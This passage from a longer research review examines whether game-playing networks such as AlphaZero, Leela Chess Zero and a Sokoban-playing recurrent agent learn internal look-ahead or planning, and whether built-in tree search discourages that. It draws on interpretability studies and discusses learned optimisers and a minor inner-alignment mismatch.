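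If the network learns to search internally, training it to imitate MCTS also influences what it searches for. The visit counts depend on the network's value estimates, so an internal search that ranked moves by the same estimates would predict the counts well. In training positions, the internal search and MCTS would therefore tend to favour the same moves, including mistakes where the value estimates were wrong.

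### How strong the network is without search

Playing strength gives a rough idea of how much the network has learned. AlphaGo Zero's tournament ratings were 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 without it. At those ratings, the network alone would be expected to win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, though an estimate this extreme depends heavily on results against the programs rated between them.

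Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network rated within 90 points of AlphaGo Fan, which used tree search and 176 graphics processors to defeat the European champion in 2015. AlphaGo Fan rated 3,144 in the same tournament, and AlphaGo Lee, which defeated Lee Sedol in 2016, rated 3,739. Training had therefore made a single pass through the network roughly as strong as a full search program from two years earlier, although AlphaGo Zero also benefited from a better network design.

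These are historical figures, but Braun's 2026 chess program depends on search in a similar way. Each doubling of the number of simulations per move added about 140 Elo between 100 and 1,000 simulations, and about 40 Elo between 10,000 and 100,000. (The largest searches evaluated several positions at once, which is faster but can slightly weaken play.) One version of the 2019 argument depends on performance no longer improving once there is enough search, but this program was still improving at 100,000 simulations.

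Braun also found that the program chose the same best move with 600 simulations as with 10,000 in only 72.4% of positions. A network that perfectly imitated the 600-simulation search would still disagree with the deeper search in more than a quarter of positions, so training with more simulations could teach it more.

Either a large collection of heuristics or a partial internal search could produce a rating of 3,055. Telling them apart requires examining the network's internal calculations, as researchers have done with Leela Chess Zero.

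### Exchanging training for search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones (2021) measured how far additional training can replace search. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and the networks from one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. He saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training and played them against one another.

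All the networks trained with searches of 64 positions. For the 9×9 board, Jones then varied the search at play time from 1 position to 512. He found that with 10 times the training computation, a program could play equally well using about a fifteenth of the computation at play time. For example, a program that needed 225 units of computation per move to reach a certain rating would need about 15 with ten times the training, and about 1 with a hundred times. This exchange stops when the search has shrunk to a single position.

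Jones was surprised that computation at play time could so easily replace computation in training, because he had thought of play-time computation as much cheaper. On reflection, he suggested that a search has to find a good move only for the current position, while training has to improve the network across every position it might meet. This is the difference between direct and amortised optimisation. The amounts being exchanged also differ greatly, since making one search 15 times larger adds little computation, while a tenfold increase in training adds a lot and is worthwhile only if the program plays many moves.

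Later experiments support the general pattern but not the exact exchange rate. Neumann and Gros's *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports that AlphaZero programs for the board games Connect Four and Pentago also gained strength predictably with more training computation and larger networks. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that developers can use such regularities to choose the best network size for a training budget in advance.

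Neumann and Gros also estimate that, if the same laws hold for Go, chess and shogi, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used networks that were too small, and that networks up to a hundred times larger would have produced stronger programs for the same training time. They caution that those games differ a good deal from the ones they tested, and that small networks run faster, which helps when moves have a time limit. Speed matters more with built-in search, because the program runs the network hundreds of times per move, but a small network has less room for the internal search that the training targets encourage.

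Jones's result shows that training can replace search in small games, at least for playing strength. His best programs played 9×9 Hex almost perfectly after about three hours of training on one graphics processor, and the network may simply have learned enough patterns to do so. It is still unknown whether training can also replace search in much harder games.

### Weakening the incentive to imitate search

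Developers could reduce the incentive by searching less during training, which would keep the targets closer to the network's first guess. Braun's experiments suggest that this might weaken the program. He trained a program to predict how much search each position needed and to divide the search budget accordingly, so almost 9% of positions received only an eighth of the usual amount. The targets agreed well with deeper searches, yet the program repeatedly finished 60 to 100 Elo behind comparable versions without this system. One explanation he offers is that a network learns little from targets close to what it already predicts.

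A more thorough change is to train the network without MCTS and add the search only at play time. AlphaGo Fan came close to this. Its policy network first learned to predict human moves and then improved by reinforcement learning, and its value network learned from games that the policy network played against itself. AlphaGo Fan was rated about 2,000 points below AlphaGo Zero, but the programs differed in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to the training method. In a closer comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design on human games. It predicted human moves better than the self-trained network, but the self-trained player was beating it within 24 hours of starting training.

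This design also leaves the network with some incentive to search internally. Human experts look ahead when they choose their moves, so a network that imitates them is still predicting the results of a search. If the network learns by playing games without MCTS, it has no built-in search to make up for its weaknesses during training, so any look-ahead it can do internally helps it win. Hubinger and colleagues expected learned search to be most useful in this situation.

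Developers could instead keep MCTS in training and drop only the policy target. The value output would still learn from games between searching players, and predicting their results may itself require look-ahead. The program would also lose the learned move probabilities that initially guide the search, so it would have to spread its visits over many poor moves. The value estimates might also get worse. When Silver and colleagues combined the policy and value networks into one, the errors in its value predictions fell and the program gained about 600 Elo, partly because learning both tasks produced more useful shared features.

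Martin and Sandholm (2024), in *AlphaZeroES*, kept the search and the network design but removed both targets and trained the weights to maximise the program's final score. Ordinary gradient descent cannot do this, because the weights affect the score through the search's all-or-nothing choices of which move to explore. They therefore used evolution strategies, a method that randomly changes the weights, measures how the score responds, and moves the weights in the direction that seems to help.

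This is much closer to what the 2019 argument assumes. The network is trained to improve the performance of the whole program, so training would not reward an internal search that merely duplicated MCTS. The program scored higher than one trained with standard AlphaZero on all five single-player tasks, which included the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and finding short routes between cities. In Sokoban and a navigation task, scores improved but the network's predictions of the search did not noticeably improve, so its move probabilities helped the search without predicting it well. In the conference version of the paper, Martin and Sandholm (2025) conclude that making a network consistent with its own search is not necessarily the same goal as making the program perform well.

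But in the route-finding task and one other, the policy loss fell about as much as it did under standard training, although nothing rewarded the network for predicting the search. This may be partly because the program ran only eight simulations per move, and such a short search tends to stay close to the network's first guess.

The networks were also tiny, with hidden layers of 16 units, and Martin and Sandholm did not test two-player games. Evolution strategies learn only from the scores of complete episodes, whereas AlphaZero's targets specify which moves to prefer in every position. Without those targets, training a network with millions of weights to play chess or Go could take far more computation.

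## Leela Chess Zero: look-ahead found inside the network

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, combines a network with hand-written Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), as AlphaZero does. Researchers found that, in some positions, the network's choice of move depends on moves that it would play later. This suggests that its weights contain look-ahead as well as heuristics, even though Leela has built-in search.

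That is evidence of look-ahead, which means using information about future moves to choose the present one. Search also involves following several lines of play and picking the one that scores best. A learned optimiser, as Hubinger and colleagues define it, must also represent the objective used to score them. A network could therefore look ahead without being a learned optimiser.

Most of the research concerns one Leela network, T82, which has 15 layers and roughly 100 million weights. Like AlphaZero's network, it learned to predict visit counts from searches, but those searches used an earlier Leela network.

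### Three ways to look for future moves

T82 is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A language model keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each word or part of a word. T82 keeps a list for each of the 64 squares of the board and revises all 64 lists in every layer. To score a move, the network's last step combines the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on (the target square). In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) guessed that earlier layers likewise store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve. They tested this with three techniques.

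Activation patching measures how much a network's output depends on the activations in one place. Researchers run the network on a position and on a slightly altered copy, perhaps with one pawn removed, in which the best move no longer works. They then run the original position again, but at one layer they replace the activations for one square with those from the altered copy. If the network now gives the best move a much lower probability, its choice depended on information in the activations they replaced.

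Each layer of the network has 24 attention heads, which carry information between squares. A head assigns a weight to each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 possible connections, and the weight determines how much information passes. Attention ablation sets one of these weights to zero, which blocks that connection and leaves the others in place.

Probing tests whether information can be easily read from the network's activations. The researchers train a small model, called a probe, to predict a future move from them. A probe may pick up information that the network never uses, so a successful probe needs support from patching or ablation.

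Jenner and colleagues report the effects of patching and ablation as a drop in log odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability that the network assigns to the best move. A drop of 1.5 lowers the move's probability from 50% to 18%.

### Future moves in tactical puzzles

Familiar patterns are often enough to find a good move, so Jenner and colleagues did not expect the network to look ahead in every position. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with a single winning first move and a known best continuation of at least three half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn). They discarded any puzzle in which a much weaker Leela network, with only 390,000 weights, gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10%. Of the rest, they kept those in which T82 gave each of these moves at least 50% and the opponent's reply was easy to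 predict. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set.

They chose the altered positions in a similar way, keeping alterations that spoiled the best move according to T82 but hardly changed the weak network's output. This made patching less likely to detect merely a simple heuristic that both networks shared.

In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Patching h4 in the middle layers greatly reduces the probability of the knight move, although no piece moves to h4 until two half-moves later. In the early layers the most important square is the one that differs between the two positions, and in the late layers it is g6, where the knight lands.

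The same pattern appears across the whole set of puzzles. At layer 10, patching the target square of the third half-move lowers the log odds of the best first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take its probability from 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues compared this with patching whichever other square had the largest effect in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the target of the first move. That lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to take the probability from 50% to 37%.

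One attention head, L12H12 (the twelfth head in layer 12), appears to carry this information back to the present move. The weight from the third half-move's target square to the first's is the largest of the head's 4,096 weights in 29.8% of puzzles. Setting that weight to zero lowers the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the other 4,095 weights together has a much smaller effect.

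Other heads seem to compute what would happen after the third half-move. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads whose connections resemble knight moves, 27 for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. In puzzles that continue beyond the third half-move, they cut the connections leading out of that move's target square in the heads that matched the piece making the move. This lowered the log odds of the best first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Cutting the same connections in heads for other pieces had little effect.

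Finally, the researchers trained a probe on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Given the target square of the first move, the probe identified the target square of the third half-move in 92% of puzzles. A probe trained on a network with random weights was right in only 15%, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself.

These results show that T82 uses information about later moves in these puzzles, but the way the puzzles were selected limits how far the results generalise. Each puzzle has only one reasonable move and one reasonable reply, while ordinary positions often have several of each. The set also contains a disproportionate number of sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set. In the remaining 17%, the effects are generally weaker, and the special connection in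 L12H12 matters less than the head's other connections combined.

Patching also shows no comparable role for the opponent's reply, which a player calculating a line would consider. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter. They add that erasing the opponent's best reply would not make the first move look worse, so patching might miss the reply even if the network had considered it.

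### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh half-moves. The seventh half-move is the solver's fourth move, after three replies. Patching the target squares of these later moves also affected the first move, though the size of the effect varied considerably by puzzle type. A probe still predicted the seventh half-move better than one trained on a random network, but its accuracy was low. Cruz thinks the seventh is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

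To find out what the effects depended on, Cruz sorted puzzles by which moves landed on the same square. L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the solver then played somewhere else. This pattern predicted the head's behaviour whether it occurred in half-moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7, so the network seems to reuse one mechanism at different depths. But the mechanism is specialised, with L12H12 playing a larger part in lines that end in checkmate and another head, L12H17, responding more strongly to lines that do not.

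Cruz also tested whether the network considers more than one line, a question Jenner and colleagues had left open. He used 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves, A and B, and T82 gave each a probability of around a half. Each first move led to its own third half-move, and all four moves had different target squares. When Cruz patched the target square of the third half-move in B's line, the probability of A often rose, and vice versa.

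Part of this effect is automatic because the probabilities must add up to 1, so anything that lowers B's score makes A more likely. The experiment shows that the network used later moves from both lines in a single pass. It does not show a separate step that compares the lines, though the network may not need one. If the score of each first move reflects where that move leads, picking the higher score compares the two lines.

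On a generous reading, this is a very small search, with two options and one main line for each. It is still far from MCTS, which uses what it has found so far to decide where to look next. No experiment has shown T82 doing this. Cruz accepts that the results cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. For instance, the network might have learned a pattern in which a knight sacrifice draws a pawn away and lets a rook give mate. Using that pattern counts as look-ahead because the rook's later move affects the choice of knight move, but the network would not need to work through the moves in order or compare them with alternatives.

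### Winning moves that the network finds and then rejects

The final layers of T82 sometimes discard a winning move that earlier layers selected. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found this in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* by using a technique called the logit lens to read off a move after each layer. They switched off the contributions of all later layers and passed the result to the part of the network that scores moves. The moves get stronger deeper in the network, from 993 Elo after layer 5 to 1,670 after the next-to-last layer and 2,268 for the complete network.

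Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which the right move ranked first in some intermediate layer but not in the final output. In 87.3% of them the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaces the solution with a quiet move (one that neither captures nor gives check).

The look-ahead in these puzzles resembles that in the solved ones. The third half-move's target square again has an unusually large effect, and a probe identifies the third half-move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. To test whether the intermediate layers needed look-ahead to find the right move, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the right move was still ranked first at the next-to-last layer. Cutting the special connection in L12H12 removed that move from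 first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 connections instead. Also cutting the corresponding connection in a second head raised the figure to 44.4%. Look-ahead may be necessary more often than this, because the information can travel by other routes. But heuristics may equally have produced some of the intermediate solutions.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the change in preferred move to a learned preference for safe play. They measured safety using an old version of Stockfish, whose hand-written evaluation scores features such as threats and king safety separately. The late layers shift towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

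They then tried to reverse this shift by steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations while the network runs. They used positions from ordinary games to find the direction in the activations that affects the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, then steered the opposite way at the next-to-last layer. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

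Steering makes the network generally more aggressive, and aggressive moves tend to solve puzzles. Steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles for which no layer had ranked the right move first, so it cannot simply have uncovered solutions that were already there. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether their safety concepts were only proxies for types of move, such as captures and checks, and found that this explained some but not all of the effect. A learned preference for safety is therefore a good explanation for many of the forgotten puzzles, although Sandmann and colleagues do not describe in detail how the network implements it.

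### What the built-in search would have taught the network

Rejecting these moves might have been correct by the network's training standard, because it was trained to match the results of a search, not to solve puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running Leela's training search, with its original settings, on every forgotten puzzle. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the right move, and that move was the most visited in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the target would almost always have favoured the solution.

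However, training reduces the average error over many positions, so a preference for safety may help overall even if it fails in unusual positions. The final layer shows this trade-off to some extent. Its cross-entropy with the training target is worse than the next-to-last layer's on forgotten puzzles (2.22 against 1.72) but better on solved ones (0.52 against 1.03).

The complete program seldom makes these mistakes, because MCTS corrects them. The next table gives the share of forgotten puzzles in which Leela plays the right first move, for each limit on the number of positions it may search. The last column gives the results when the move probabilities come from the next-to-last layer instead.

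| Positions searched | Normal network | Probabilities from next-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Keeping the internal solution helps a great deal when the search is tiny but hardly at all when it is large. This supports part of the 2019 argument, because in these puzzles a large enough hand-written search makes the network's own look-ahead almost redundant during play. Training still produced look-ahead, as one might expect given the incentive to imitate the search.

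### Does the network represent an objective?

The experiments have not identified an objective that T82's internal look-ahead serves. To find one, researchers would need to locate a quantity that the network computes for the outcome of each line, and show that changing it changes which first move the network ranks highest. The information that L12H12 carries back from h4 might be a rating of this kind, or it might only indicate that a rook can reach h4.

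The value estimate, the most obvious candidate, shares almost all of its computation with the move probabilities, but it does not reflect the win in the forgotten puzzles. On average it gives the solver a 21.6% chance of winning and a 36.3% chance of losing. Once the right move is played, the estimated chance of winning rises to 75.6%, which is why MCTS finds the solution easily.

To explain this, Sandmann and colleagues averaged the value estimates after every legal move, weighting each by the probability that the network gave to the move. The average chance of winning was 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. The value estimate therefore seems to predict what will happen if the network plays as it usually does, whereas a search for the best move would give most weight to the best continuation. This result does not support the idea that T82 searches internally for the position with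 the highest value, though it does not rule out an internal search that uses some other standard.

The preference for safety is not clearly an objective of this kind either. Sandmann and colleagues inferred it from the moves the network favours, using Stockfish's concepts as a substitute for whatever the network represents. It also appears to act against the look-ahead. In the forgotten puzzles, look-ahead often points to the right move and a learned habit overrules it, whereas Hubinger and colleagues worried about an internal search that competently pursues the wrong goal.

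### A chess network trained on Stockfish's evaluations

A similar network can learn from a search without having one built around it. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16, which searches extensively, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million human games on Lichess. This produced 15.3 billion examples, with a limit of 50 milliseconds per example. They trained transformers with up to 270 million weights to predict these estimates. To play, the program uses the network to rate each legal move and picks the highest-rated one, with no tree search.

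The largest network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs there was only 2,299, so the first figure says little about how it compares with other engines. Ruoss and colleagues made that comparison in a separate tournament and also tested the programs on 10,000 puzzles:

| Program | Tree search in play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
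|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish-trained transformer | No | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, move probabilities only | No | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, move probabilities only | No | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value estimates only | No | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |

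Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the transformer's training data, so it cannot have memorised most of the answers. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that it learned to approximate Stockfish's evaluations, including the results of Stockfish's search. The transformer is still 412 Elo weaker than the version of Stockfish it learned from, and they do not think that a larger network alone would necessarily close the gap. Leela's network also loses 566 Elo when it plays from its move probabilities without MCTS. Ruoss and colleagues caution against reading too much into comparisons between programs that were trained differently and receive different amounts of the game's history.

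Jenner and colleagues point out that this transformer resembles T82 in design and strength, and suggest that it too may have learned to look ahead or search internally. Its strength alone doesn't show whether it has. If it does look ahead, then look-ahead doesn't need MCTS in the finished program to develop, and predicting the results of a search may be enough.

Imitating search also has a drawback for a network that has to play without it. The network trains on positions from games between players that search, but its own weaker play leads to different positions. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes an attempt to correct this in a network of the same general design as T82. After learning to imitate searches, the network continues training by playing games without search and is rewarded only for the results. This second stage directly rewards any internal look-ahead that helps the network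 win.

T82 and the Stockfish-trained transformer both learned from the results of searches, so comparing them cannot show whether a network with no search anywhere in its training would look ahead more, less or not at all.

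## Sokoban: planning learned without built-in search

Leela's network learned from the results of searches, so its look-ahead may come from imitating them. Researchers have studied an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban to see what training produces without a search to imitate. The agent learned only from rewards, and no hand-written search chose its moves during training or afterwards. It still learned to plan dozens of moves ahead, and some of the researchers who studied it consider it a learned optimiser.

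In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes across a grid onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. One careless push can make a level unsolvable long before the mistake becomes obvious, so pushing the nearest box towards the nearest target often fails. The general form of the game is PSPACE-complete, which roughly means that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. No known method solves all such problems quickly.

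Most of the research uses Boxoban, a collection of computer-generated levels. Each level has four boxes, four targets and an 8 × 8 playing area. The medium and hard sets consist of levels that earlier trained agents failed to solve in ten attempts. An agent gets 10 points for finishing a level, 1 point for each box it puts on a target, and a small penalty for every move.

### An agent that benefits from extra time

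Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the agent, called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. "Model-free" means that the agent has no rules or simulator for trying out moves. It sees the board, moves, and receives rewards.

DRC is a recurrent network, so it carries a memory from one move to the next. The memory is laid out like the board, with a list of numbers for every square. The main version has three layers and runs them three times before each move. This repetition is useful for search, but DRC has no built-in procedure for listing possible moves, simulating them or comparing the results.

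After a billion training steps, DRC solved 99% of test levels from the easiest set. A large ResNet, a standard image-processing network with no memory, solved 96%. Three networks whose structure imitated a planning method did worse, solving between 56% and 84%. One of them, ATreeC, solved 57%. It is closely related to TreeQN, the 2019 paper's example of a network with a built-in tree search.

Guez and colleagues also made trained agents wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so the network kept running while the board stayed the same. This raised DRC's success rate on medium levels by about 5%, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve.

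Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour: whether an agent copes with new situations, learns from limited data and makes good use of extra thinking time. Their DRC agent did all three, but Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by what happens inside it, so these results could not establish whether DRC was one.

### Reading and changing the agent's plans

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a DRC agent's memory to predict two things about each square: the direction, if any, in which the agent would next push a box off it, and the direction, if any, from which the agent would next step onto it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. A probe given the memory for a single square did almost as well as one also given the memory for neighbouring squares, so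 the network stores each part of its plan at the square it concerns.

Together, the predictions form routes from boxes to targets. As the network runs, these routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at a time, and the network sometimes replaces an obvious but blocked route with a longer one. Bush and colleagues compare this to parallel bidirectional search, which looks for a path from both ends at once. When they made the agent wait for five steps, the plans in its memory became steadily better predictions of what it went on to do.

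To test whether the agent uses these plans, the researchers designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They altered the agent's memory to mark the squares on the short route as "never" and to point the agent or box towards the long one. They counted the change as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made changes of similar size using probes with random weights.

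| Successful changes of route | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random probes' results varied widely, but the trained probes did better in every layer. Bush and colleagues also tested the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The better a probe could read plans from the final layer at a given point, the more extra medium levels the agent solved when it had five steps to wait.

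In *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on harder levels. Their probe could predict box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They also explained why waiting helps. In levels that the agent solved only with extra time, it otherwise pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, before its plan was complete.

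Training also taught the agent to give up some reward for more computation. Early in a level it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, and its plan improves faster than usual while it does so. Making it wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of these early circles. The agent loses 0.1 points per step in this version, so it loses 0.6 points by pacing for six steps. Finishing is worth 10 points, so this pacing breaks even if it raises the chance of finishing by 6 percentage points, or somewhat less, because an agent that gets stuck keeps losing points until time runs out.

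### How the network builds a plan

A probe shows that a plan is present but not how the network produces it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the process from the network's weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Each layer of DRC has 32 channels, and each channel is effectively a map of the board, with one number for every square. They found that 59 of the network's 96 channels record future movements. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means that the agent plans to push a box right from that square. Erasing what these path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

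The network builds its plan in these channels roughly as follows.

1. It marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets as the beginnings of routes.
2. Small grids of weights, called plan-extension kernels, lengthen each route by one square at a time. Some work forwards from the boxes and others backwards from the targets. The kernels that continue in a straight line are stronger than those that turn, so routes usually turn only when something blocks them.
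3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same kernels spread these back along a blocked route, erasing it and letting an alternative grow.
4. Where two routes would push a box in different directions from the same square, each suppresses the other. The stronger one soon eliminates the weaker.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of these steps by interfering with them. In one level, the network follows a route into a dead end, erases it back to an earlier junction and tries another direction. When the researchers made the negative numbers at the wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall. In a level with two equally good routes, the network kept both when the researchers cut the connections through which the routes suppress each other.

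The process fits the 2019 paper's compression argument for learned search. The kernels apply the same few weights at every square, and they work on boards larger than any in training. The original network solved a winding test level on boards up to 15 × 15, and strengthening the weights that update its memory by 20% extended this to 25 × 25. But DRC's design makes it use the same weights everywhere, which may have made this kind of solution unusually easy to find.

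Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting weights. But they do not know how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes its plan.

### What evaluates the plans

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) distinguished having a plan from searching, which requires comparing several plans by value. They concluded, with low confidence, that DRC does not search. They looked for a value attached to each plan and found none. Extra time also did not help DRC most on the levels that required more work from A*, a standard search algorithm.

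In the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues instead argue that the strength of a route in the path channels serves as its value. Targets strengthen routes, obstacles weaken them, and the network selects the strongest one. On this basis, they say DRC demonstrates that there are learned optimisers that act in an environment.

The learned standard also differs from the reward. Every move reduces the reward, so a longer route should have a lower value, but a route's strength does not reflect its length. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because that one tends to connect first. An experiment showed this by starting the network's memory with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route, but when that route was three squares short, it chose the shorter one. This is a small and harmless failure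 of inner alignment, if route strength counts as an objective.

Whether DRC is a learned optimiser depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly represents" in the 2019 definition. DRC uses the same numbers to represent a route and to rate it, so it has no separate score that it could apply to any plan. It does have a value output, but Taufeeque and colleagues think this probably counts the squares in the finished plan, in which case it does not help choose the plan. However, DRC considers competing routes, rejects those that fail and selects among the rest by a consistent standard. That is considerably closer to a learned optimiser than anything researchers have found in Leela's network.

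### MCTSnets: a tree search with learned parts

Programmers can also write the outline of a search and let training fill in the details. Guez, Weber and colleagues (2018) did this in *Learning to Search with MCTSnets*, also using Sokoban. An MCTSnet runs simulations like those of ordinary Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) and uses the game's true rules to compute the result of each simulated move.

An MCTSnet stores a list of 128 numbers for each position instead of visit counts and average values, and training determines what the numbers represent. One learned network fills in the list for a new position, another chooses which moves to follow, and a third updates the lists on the way back up the search tree. A fourth uses the list at the root to choose the real move.

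With 25 simulations per move, MCTSnet solved 84% of levels. Ordinary MCTS with a learned value network solved about 30% with the same number of simulations and needed about 20 times as many to match MCTSnet. A version that also had a learned policy network solved about 65%. To check that MCTSnet was using its simulations, Guez and colleagues trained an otherwise identical network in which simulated moves left the position unchanged. It performed worse, despite having the same number of weights and doing the same amount of computation.

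The goal of this search is harder to identify. Training rewarded the MCTSnet for choosing the same moves as a much longer ordinary search, with about 2,000 simulations per move. That search used an explicit standard, supplied by the game's rewards and a value network. The MCTSnet has to reproduce its choices but doesn't have to store anything resembling a value. Whatever standard it applies is spread across the lists of numbers and the networks that update and read them.

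MCTSnet therefore loses direct access to the objective, which Mikulik considered the main benefit of hard-coded search. A tree search provides this benefit only if it compares moves using a number whose meaning the programmers have fixed, such as Q in AlphaZero.

### The experiment that would test the 2019 claim

Testing the 2019 claim requires training the same network on the same levels with and without built-in search, then measuring how much internal planning each version has learned. AlphaZero's training also gives its network a reason to imitate the search, so the experiment needs a third version to separate the two effects:

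1. No search. The network chooses every move, and training rewards it for solving levels, as with DRC.
2. Search for choosing moves only. MCTS chooses every move with the network's help. Training rewards the results of the whole program and never compares the network's output with the search's.
3. Search targets. MCTS chooses every move, and training also pushes the network to predict its visit counts, as in AlphaZero.

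In the second version, MCTS has to run while the network trains. Adding it only to the finished network from the first version would leave the weights and the internal planning unchanged. That would be a useful extra test of how far MCTS makes the planning redundant, but it could not show whether built-in search discourages a network from learning to plan.

If the 2019 argument is right, the second network should plan less internally than the first. If imitation encourages planning, the third should plan more than the second, and perhaps more than the first. Repeating the second version with different search budgets would also test the premises missing from the toy model. A larger budget should reduce internal planning if the two kinds of search mostly find the same things, but make little difference if they simply add to each other.

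The Sokoban studies already provide suitable measurements. With MCTS switched off, researchers could test how far ahead a probe can predict box movements, how reliably changing the plan changes the agent's behaviour, and how much the agent gains from waiting. They could then look for plan-extension kernels. They should compare networks that solve similar numbers of levels, not only networks with equal training, because a weak player may have few good plans to detect.

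The second version would be the hardest to train, because ordinary gradient descent is not enough. The evolution strategies that Martin and Sandholm used in *AlphaZeroES* would work but may be slow for a network of DRC's size, about 1.3 million weights. Another option is the method used in MCTSnet, which samples simulated moves from learned probabilities and trains the network to make a choice more likely if it improved the final answer. Researchers would also have to decide what happens to DRC's memory when the search jumps from one branch to another.

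None of these Sokoban studies made the three-way comparison. In 2019, Guez and colleagues combined a small DRC network with a hand-written search called Levin tree search. The combination solved 94% of the hard levels in 10 hours, while a larger DRC network without search solved 80% in under 48 minutes. They also trained DRC networks to imitate an expert player. They used these experiments to study performance and did not compare how much planning each network did internally. Martin and Sandholm's Sokoban program came close to the second version, but they did not compare internal plans. Bush and colleagues leave the effect of training conditions on learned planning to future work.

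Comparing DRC with Leela's T82 network cannot replace this experiment, because they differ in much more than whether they had a search to learn from:

| | DRC | T82 |
|---|---|---|
| Game | One-player puzzle | Two-player chess |
| Learned from | Rewards | Results of searches |
| Network | Recurrent, about 1.3 million weights | Transformer, about 100 million weights |
| Memory between moves | Yes | No |
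| Positions examined | Standard and specially built levels | Mostly puzzles selected for difficult tactics |

Any of these differences could affect how much planning a network learns or how easily researchers can find it. A Sokoban route, for instance, stays valid until the agent changes it, while a chess plan may fail as soon as the opponent replies. DRC can also continue with an earlier plan, whereas T82 has to start again at every move. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet that plays Sokoban, so memory does not seem essential, but it may make planning easier to learn.

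DRC shows that a network can learn to plan without a search to imitate, and T82 shows that built-in search does not always prevent look-ahead from developing. Both findings could hold whether or not the 2019 claim is true. Without MCTS, T82 might have needed to look further ahead by itself, or it might have learned less look-ahead because it had no search results to learn from.

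## MuZero: built-in search over a learned model

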